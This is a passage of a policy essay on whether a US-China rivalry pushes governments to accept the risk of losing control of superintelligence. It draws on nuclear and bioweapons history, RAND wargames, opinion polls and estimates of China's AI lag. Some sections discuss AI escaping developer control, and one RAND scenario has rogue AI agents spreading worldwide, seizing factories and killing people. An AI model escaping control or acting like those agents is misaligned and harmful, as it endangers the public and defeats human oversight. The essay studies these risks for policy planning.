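Mazarr would rather have the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. He proposes dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little, and preparing society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

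Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, with no single moment at which one side could seize control. The plan could make war less likely, but much of the incentive to race would remain because he also wants the United States to avoid falling far behind. Scattered and hidden data centres would also be harder to inspect if the two governments later agreed to slow down.

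## What earlier weapons races show about accepting risk

Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM draw opposite lessons from the Cold War, when governments feared a rival and had to decide how much danger to accept. Documents from that period and from the earlier wartime race for the atomic bomb show what officials believed and how often they were wrong.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Within a few weeks in the summer of 1942, Arthur Compton faced fears about both a rival and the technology itself. On 22 June he warned Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence reports and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did. In July, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons.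 One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air.

Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made it hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which would heat the air around them and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, went to see Compton about the problem. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) puts this visit in 1943, but Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting, remembered it as 1942. Compton and Oppenheimer decided that the danger of a German bomb meant they had to continue, while others worked out how large the risk of igniting the atmosphere was.

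Continuing work on the bomb did not yet endanger anyone, because only an explosion could ignite the air. The physicists had three years to check their calculations before the first test. Developers of superintelligence may not have a similar safe period, because a system could escape their control while they are still building it.

Bethe quickly found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he called the idea "absolute nonsense" and said that later work by Emil Konopinski had settled the question before the test. The best-known written analysis is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed in August 1946, a year after the test. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air radiates it away. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated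 how easily nitrogen would react, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extremely high temperatures, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs far larger than those planned could produce such temperatures. They still ended the report by calling for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

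The three-in-a-million figure, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as their standard of caution, has much weaker support. It comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Nautilus reports it as the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project. Horgan gives a figure nine times lower, one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that no such probability had ever existed, because ignition was impossible. Nautilus adds that many of Compton's quotes in the article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place.

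Bethe may have grown more certain over the years. Time quotes him telling a Senate committee, after his work on the bomb, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts.

A very low estimate also depends on the calculation behind it being right. If there was one chance in 1,000 that the calculation contained a serious mistake, and one chance in 100 of ignition given such a mistake, that alone would make the risk ten in a million, over three times Compton's supposed limit. Weapons designers did make serious mistakes. They expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954, to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15, according to a caption in Bethe's *1950* (2025), a republished essay. But the case against ignition had wide margins,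 so a mistake of that size in one quantity would not necessarily have overturned it.

This episode is poor evidence that rivalry makes people accept a large risk of catastrophe. The physicists studied the danger seriously and concluded that it was negligible. They took any remaining risk on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot have been the reason.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg about a similar danger, that a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer said Hitler was not pleased by the prospect. But according to Nautilus, the German project stayed small because its scientists doubted they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war.

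### Building the bomb after Germany had dropped out

American officials were slow to give up their belief in a German bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making little progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while other explanations remained possible. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in the spring of 1945.

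Groves had reason to be careful, because failing to find a secret project does not prove that none exists. But the same reasoning can justify continuing almost any programme for as long as the rival keeps secrets.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined to deter Hitler from using one. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he said he had stayed until then because the Germans might still have found a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a later essay, he recalls why colleagues with similar doubts remained. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists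 had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

By then the Soviet Union was replacing Germany as the main rival. Rotblat recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were still American allies. He also told this story to a writer for The New York Review of Books, but both accounts rest on his memory of one conversation, and Groves may have been speaking loosely.

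Fear of Germany made the Manhattan Project urgent, but once the project had money, staff and other uses for the bomb, it could continue without that fear. A programme to build superintelligence could similarly begin as a response to China and continue even if the rivalry ended or China turned out not to be competing.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Many American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1957 and 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 within a few years, which might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting about missile production. John F.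 Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

The missile gap was in America's favour. On 21 September 1961, National Intelligence Estimate 11-8/1-61 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire missiles at the United States, down from 50 to 100 in the June estimate. Much of the new evidence came from photographs taken by the first American spy satellites. Historians now put the real number at about four, at a time when the United States had dozens.

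The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had given the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and the Army and Navy much lower ones. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar pattern in other rivalries, where groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competition exaggerated foreign threats.

Correcting the error did not stop the build-up. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, but the administration still sped up its missile programmes that spring. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. It could use satellites to count existing Soviet missiles, but not to learn how many more the Soviet Union would build. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet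 plans.

The American lead in turn worried the Soviet Union. Historians usually count it among Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles in 1962 to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. His aide Theodore Sorensen later wrote that Kennedy put the chance of war during the crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even".

The Cuban missile crisis is the best historical example of a leader accepting a double-digit risk of catastrophe because of a rival. Kennedy estimated the risk himself, although he did so afterwards and we know of it through an aide. He also found an alternative to war or defeat, rejecting advice to bomb the missile sites and ending the crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. He could keep reassessing the danger as messages arrived from Moscow, whereas a government that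 had lost control of a superintelligence would have no chance to change course.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Biological weapons are a closer comparison to loss of control, because germs can escape from the people who make them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

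The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. Biopreparat and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the plant. The plant may have released less than a gram of spores. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for over a decade, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote from secondhand accounts that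 workers had failed to replace a filter.

Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the outbreak. Escaped smallpox could have killed people in many countries, including ones that had no part in the rivalry. Secrecy also made the accident harder to deal with, because the military did not tell local doctors what they were treating.

It is less clear that rivalry caused Soviet leaders to accept this risk. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States was still running a secret programme. If the leaders believed this too, they may have expanded their programme out of fear of falling behind. But the armed forces also wanted the weapons, and biologists could use the programme to get money for modern genetics. No known document shows Soviet leaders weighing the chance of a leak against the danger of American superiority. A forgotten filter suggests ordinary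 carelessness, which can happen in any large laboratory.

The Soviet Union kept going after the United States stopped. That is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, but it might also have happened in a trust game, because the convention gave Soviet officials no way to check that the American halt was real. Either way, the episode shows that a public promise to stop can fail when nobody can verify it.

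The American decision to stop is encouraging, but the United States gave up little. It already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and many American officials doubted that biological weapons would be useful in war. In race-model terms, the winner's advantage was small. Governments that consider superintelligence decisive would find it much harder to stop.

### Restraint between rivals

The United States made an early attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race. In June 1946, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activities. The authority would inspect countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

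The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then agree on controls. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open itself to inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main American proposals in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet agreement they were never carried out. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and he may never have intended to stop it. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to meet some of the same obstacles.

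The United States was the only nuclear power until August 1949, but its lead, which had looked decisive in 1945, brought it less power than many people had expected. It did not prevent the Soviet takeover of eastern Europe or force Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan. The country had only a small number of bombs for most of that time, and its leaders did not want another world war. Superintelligence might be different if it could rapidly improve itself and produce its own weapons, but the nuclear example is a reason to doubt that being first would be decisive.

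Smaller measures succeeded. During the Cuban crisis, official messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took many hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, later known as the hotline. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain their fleet movements. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in 2026 has a similar purpose. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but it does not make anyone build fewer weapons.

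Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code. American forces began fitting them to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. Washington shared the idea with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too, and because it could explain the general principle without revealing how to build a better bomb. When China asked for similar help in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused for fear of revealing too much about American weapon designs. Sharing AI safety research could raise the same problem if a method for controlling a model also made it more capable.

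People who fear being too slow may resist even useful locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Strategic Air Command kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay an order to fire. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, officers gave up a safety measure because of a rival, as the third link in the claim describes.

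The measures that succeeded didn't reduce either side's military power, and they could start without one government trusting the other to disarm. The Baruch Plan required giving up military power and trusting the other side to disarm. A pause in the race to superintelligence would be closer to the Baruch Plan, while an exchange of safety methods would be closer to the locks on nuclear weapons.

### How far the comparison reaches

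These episodes are few and famous, and most involve the same two governments. Cases in which officials quietly refused a risk are easier to overlook. The surviving records are also uneven, since American archives are far more open than Soviet ones.

Historians can study these events only because humanity survived them. If the atmosphere had ignited in 1945, no one would be left to describe the mistake, so the fact that it didn't ignite is weak evidence that the physicists judged the risk well. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their 2023 overview that luck, more than wisdom, has prevented nuclear war. They describe a Soviet submarine near Cuba in 1962 whose captain and political officer had both approved firing a nuclear torpedo. The flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Rendall and colleagues warn that decades without nuclear war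 have made governments complacent, and that early success in controlling AI could have the same effect.

Nuclear weapons also have no goals. They stay where people put them until someone launches them or an accident happens. The nearest exception is the Soviet "dead hand", which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating launch decisions. Germs spread without human help, but they can't plan to avoid containment. Physicists in 1942 could also calculate whether burning air would produce more energy than it lost. Nobody has a similar calculation for whether a superintelligence will obey its developers.

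Governments also owned the earlier programmes. Groves could have ordered work on the bomb to stop, but private companies now build the most advanced AI systems and compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology in the AI race than in the nuclear arms race. Companies can also sell each more capable model as soon as it is ready, whereas the atomic bomb brought in no revenue, so American companies would have a reason to hurry even if the US government stopped fearing China.

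## What players of simulation games and survey respondents choose

The history of weapons races can't show what the same leaders would have done without a rival. Researchers could test this in a game or survey by changing only whether China is racing, but hardly anyone seems to have done so for superintelligence. The existing games and polls mostly show what people choose when a rival is included from the start or isn't mentioned.

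### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players take the roles of the US and Chinese governments and of AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The teams decide which research to pursue and how to deal with each other, while facilitators introduce events. In 2024, facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years described the patterns they had seen.

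In their experience, races made the simulated world less stable, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements but had difficulty making them robust. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

The agreements suggest that at least some players saw themselves in a trust game, since a team that preferred to race whatever the others did would have little reason to negotiate. But such a team might still sign an agreement to slow its rivals. The facilitators also saw corporate and national interests diverge, so any corner-cutting may not have been a response to the other country.

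These are the impressions of people who ran the games, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often players race. The designers also built the exercise to simulate a race, so when players race, it is partly a result of the design. Facilitators who think cooperation is essential may also unintentionally judge cooperative teams more favorably.

### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put players only in American roles. Ten to 16 people act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They discuss a crisis, learn how it has developed, and recommend what the president should do. Each exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's undated page *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number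 of simulations in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario that most closely matches the fear of losing a race. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have already crossed a threshold for AGI and asks the government for support.

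Players often wanted to invest more in AI and relax energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's, while those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

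This fits the claim that a belief in a decisive prize makes officials less cautious, but it doesn't show that the belief causes the lack of caution. The players may have formed their views of both China and AI safety before the game. Someone who has never taken loss of control seriously will pay more attention to China. To test this, RAND could tell half the groups that China has a crash programme and the other half that it doesn't, with everything else the same. If the first half recommended fewer precautions, fear of the rival would be the likely reason.

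The scenario also establishes through intelligence reports that China is racing, which real officials would have to find out for themselves. Players discussed whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. Real officials might wait for such a judgment, but a two-hour game leaves little time for one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, describes four runs of a scenario in which control has already been lost. A cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that have spread around the world, seized factories and given no sign of their goals.

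The players' view of China depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they said, it would be an act of war, and the United States would need to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had launched it, the United States would immediately need China's help to lock down networks. Players thought doing both would be very difficult. Uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive responses.

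Rivalry could therefore make loss of control worse even if it never made a developer hurry. If the American government suspected China, it might spend the first week preparing for war with the country whose help it needed most, while the AI continued to spread. The players' later willingness to work with Beijing is mildly encouraging, but by then the danger was obvious and they had no lead to give up, so it is weak evidence of whether they would have slowed down before the accident.

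Some of the players had made this kind of decision in real life. The four runs had 50 players: 33 analysts and 17 current or former government officials, seven of them at principal level. One of the 12 players in the third group was an official. RAND invited people partly because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so the players had probably thought about loss of control more than most officials have. No team represented Beijing, so the exercises can't show how two governments would react to each other.

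Girven says the goal is "not prediction but preparedness", and Smith and colleagues mostly report what information and plans the players wished they had. RAND's observers worked from notes of the discussions and changed the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs. Such exercises are a sensible way to find gaps in crisis planning, but they can't establish how much risk a president would accept.

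The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published the scenario AI 2027, offers on its *About Us* page to run its own tabletop exercise for groups that ask. No count of how its games ended appears to be public. The group has a strong view of the right answer, and in July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Any count would therefore need careful reading, because designers who expect a race to end badly may write rules that lead to that result.

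### Experiments in which everyone can lose

A controlled experiment could avoid some of these problems. Players would choose between speed and safety with real money at stake. The fastest would win a prize, but a careless winner could cost everyone their earnings. No published experiment with human subjects seems to have used quite this design. The closest are experiments on climate change, in which players share the danger but don't compete to be first.

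In the best-known of these, which the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published in 2008, groups of six students tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster. Each student started with €40 and could pay into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the group, that everyone lost it.

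If the members of a group shared the cost equally, each kept €20. If nobody paid, each could expect to keep €4 at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Five of the ten groups facing the 90 per cent risk reached the target, compared with one of ten at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent.

A larger risk therefore made people more careful, as the trust-game models predict. But half the groups still failed when failure would almost certainly cost them their money, even though no student gained from another's loss. A race for superintelligence adds a prize for being first, which should make restraint harder. On the other hand, the students were anonymous and couldn't talk, while two governments can negotiate for years. The students also stood to lose at most €40, so their indifference to a 10 per cent risk is weak evidence of how anyone would treat a 10 per cent risk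 of extinction.

Another experiment, by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012), suggests why AI may be a harder case. Most groups avoided disaster when players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but almost all groups failed when players knew only a range. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so each government can hope that a slightly more capable system would still be safe.

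### What Americans say about waiting

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports the project. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

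FLI also polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work at FLI, say the 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the result, but people can see AI as a threat to humanity without wanting its development to stop. The paper also reports more relevant evidence, that about 60 per cent of Americans backed the six-month pause FLI proposed in 2023.

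The 64 per cent result is good evidence that most Americans don't want a reckless project, but much weaker evidence that they would stop while China continued. Someone who would pause only if China did, or who had never thought about China, could agree with the poll's statement. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed the Statement because an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The poll doesn't show how many of the 64 per cent would change their minds if they heard that argument.

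Polls also show support for caution when they mention slower development or foreign competition. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. In a 2024 poll that mentioned foreign competition, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked whether the country should move as fast as possible to be the first to get extremely powerful AI, or take a careful, controlled approach. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach.

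In their answers to the second question, Americans seemed to prefer being safe to being first, but some may have chosen caution because they were afraid of China. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and it did not mention what would happen if China got there first.

Comparing these polls can't show whether naming China changes people's answers, because the questions differ in too many other ways. To test that, a pollster would have to ask one group about delaying superintelligence and another group the same question with a clause saying that China might continue. A third group's question could say that China had agreed to stop and that inspectors could check. If support fell in the second group and recovered in the third, many respondents would be treating the race as a trust game. None of the polls above made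 this comparison.

### Chinese and expert opinion

Surveys in China seem to be mostly about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Beijing might therefore face less public pressure to slow down, although people who like translation apps and medical software can still oppose building a system that nobody can control. Ipsos's online sample in China was more urban, educated and affluent than the population as a whole, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise a technology that the government promotes.

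AI researchers are more divided than the American public. In the 2023 survey that Roussel and colleagues used to estimate risk, researchers chose the pace of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower pace, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. The question didn't mention China or superintelligence, and they answered it before the models and accidents of 2026. Many of them also saw a serious risk of catastrophe, so experts who worry about the danger don't necessarily want to slow down.

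### From opinions to decisions

A poll respondent risks nothing by choosing caution, but a president who does so might take the blame for an American defeat. The president will also have heard intelligence briefings that the respondent hasn't. And while the respondent can approve of safety in general, the president has to act on a particular proposal and guess what Beijing will do.

Voters punish leaders only over issues that decide their vote, and someone who favours a pause on AI may vote on the cost of living. Opinion could also shift quickly after a frightening report about China, much as the supposed missile gap helped Kennedy's campaign in 1960. Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, but they worry about public anger and could see a serious AI accident as a threat to their rule.

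Public opinion still has some influence. The Trump administration cared enough about AI's unpopularity to rename it, and politicians who already want stricter rules can use a figure like 64 per cent to defend them. A leader who wanted to pause would probably have the support of many Americans, though that support might fall if an opponent accused the leader of surrendering to China.

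## How close China is to the United States in models and chips

In the race models, how much risk a government takes depends partly on how close its rival is. Estimates from 2026 of how far China is behind the United States range from about six weeks to eight months, largely because researchers compare different things.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most estimates of China's lag look backward, measuring how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese model. Forward-looking estimates forecast how long China will need to match the best American model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated both in July for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The backward-looking estimate put Kimi K3 about five months behind. The forward-looking estimate was that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos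 Preview about 11 months after its launch. The forward-looking lag is more relevant to a race for dominance, but it is less certain because it assumes that current trends continue.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's first public analysis of the gap in cyber abilities.

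| Estimate | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models, general ability |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight and closed models, general ability |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields |
| AISI, quoted by Clark, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cyber tasks only |
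| scaling01, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 and American models, general ability, preliminary scores |

Epoch AI's four-month figure measures the gap between the best open-weight and closed models, not between China and the United States. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. The best open-weight models in 2026 have been Chinese and the best closed ones American, so the open-closed gap has been similar to the gap between the countries. But American companies also publish open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If Alibaba took the Chinese lead with a closed model, China could catch up without any change in the open-closed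 gap. OpenAI could eliminate that gap by publishing its best model, but that would not bring China any closer to the United States.

Even as an estimate of the gap between open and closed models, four months is rough. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 index points and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months. The uneven timing of releases may explain the difference.

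### Why the tests disagree

Developers usually report better results for their own models than outside evaluators do. DeepSeek reported that its V4 Pro model was level with American models that were two months old, but CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)). It finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts each model's ability into a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

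The size of the gap depended on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, an unpublished software test, they got 44 and 78 per cent. Companies can train for public tests, and the questions can end up in training data by accident, so unpublished tests are better evidence of general ability. CAISI saw a similar pattern with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, so it may not be neutral. But it says it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results.

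*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies may run the models badly.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made the lag look much smaller. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages, which led to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But that index heavily weights short programming tasks and work with software tools, which Moonshot may have concentrated on.

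AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models. CAISI warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than usual because it comes from a single benchmark.

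By the autumn, new American models had widened the gap again. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3* gives OpenAI's model 53 points and Moonshot's 44. In November Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models. On cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in October. The lag seems to shrink when a strong Chinese model comes out and grow with the next American release, so headlines from the week of a release are a poor guide to its usual size.

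All these estimates compare models that companies have released or announced. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and companies may hold other models back for longer. An American company that delays a release for safety reasons makes China look closer than it is. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though scaling01 thinks they do less safety testing before release.

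In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind". That range would make the race look closer to officials than CAISI's estimate of eight months.

### Computing power, chips, electricity and money

The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog post, puts US computing power at ten times China's, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. The post also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, or ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate.

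These are projections from before 2026. It is also hard to decide which computing power counts as China's, because a Chinese company can rent American chips in Malaysia. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the Institute for Progress expected rented overseas data centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. A count of chips in China would miss the rented share.

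A large advantage in computing power has given the United States only a modest lead in models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference of about four months at the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and neither model's figure includes the computation used for failed experiments or for serving customers. Still, the comparison suggests that a company behind the leader can get much of the leader's performance with far less computation, perhaps because it already knows which methods work.

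China is also far behind in making AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he was defending his department's policy. Nvidia sells millions, and its best chips are more powerful than Huawei's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The American advantage relies on Taiwan's factories.

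China has an advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. But national totals don't show how much power each country can supply to new AI data centres, and extra power is of little use to an AI company without chips.

Spending is the hardest input to compare. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), which summarises Stanford University's AI Index, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Private investment figures leave out Chinese state funds and much of what large companies in both countries spend on their own data centres, so they can't show how much more America spends in total. The same summary puts the countries' best models only 2.7 per cent apart in score, but that doesn't show how many months the gap would take to close.

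### Export controls up to November 2026

Successive American governments have tried to preserve the lead in chips through export controls. The earlier steps appear in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay that opposes them:

- In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.
- In 2023 it changed the performance limits to cover more chips, and it later added more Chinese companies and more chipmaking tools.
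- In January 2025 it announced a licensing system for AI chips around the world. The Trump administration said that spring that it would not enforce it.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. It allowed them again that summer.
- In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

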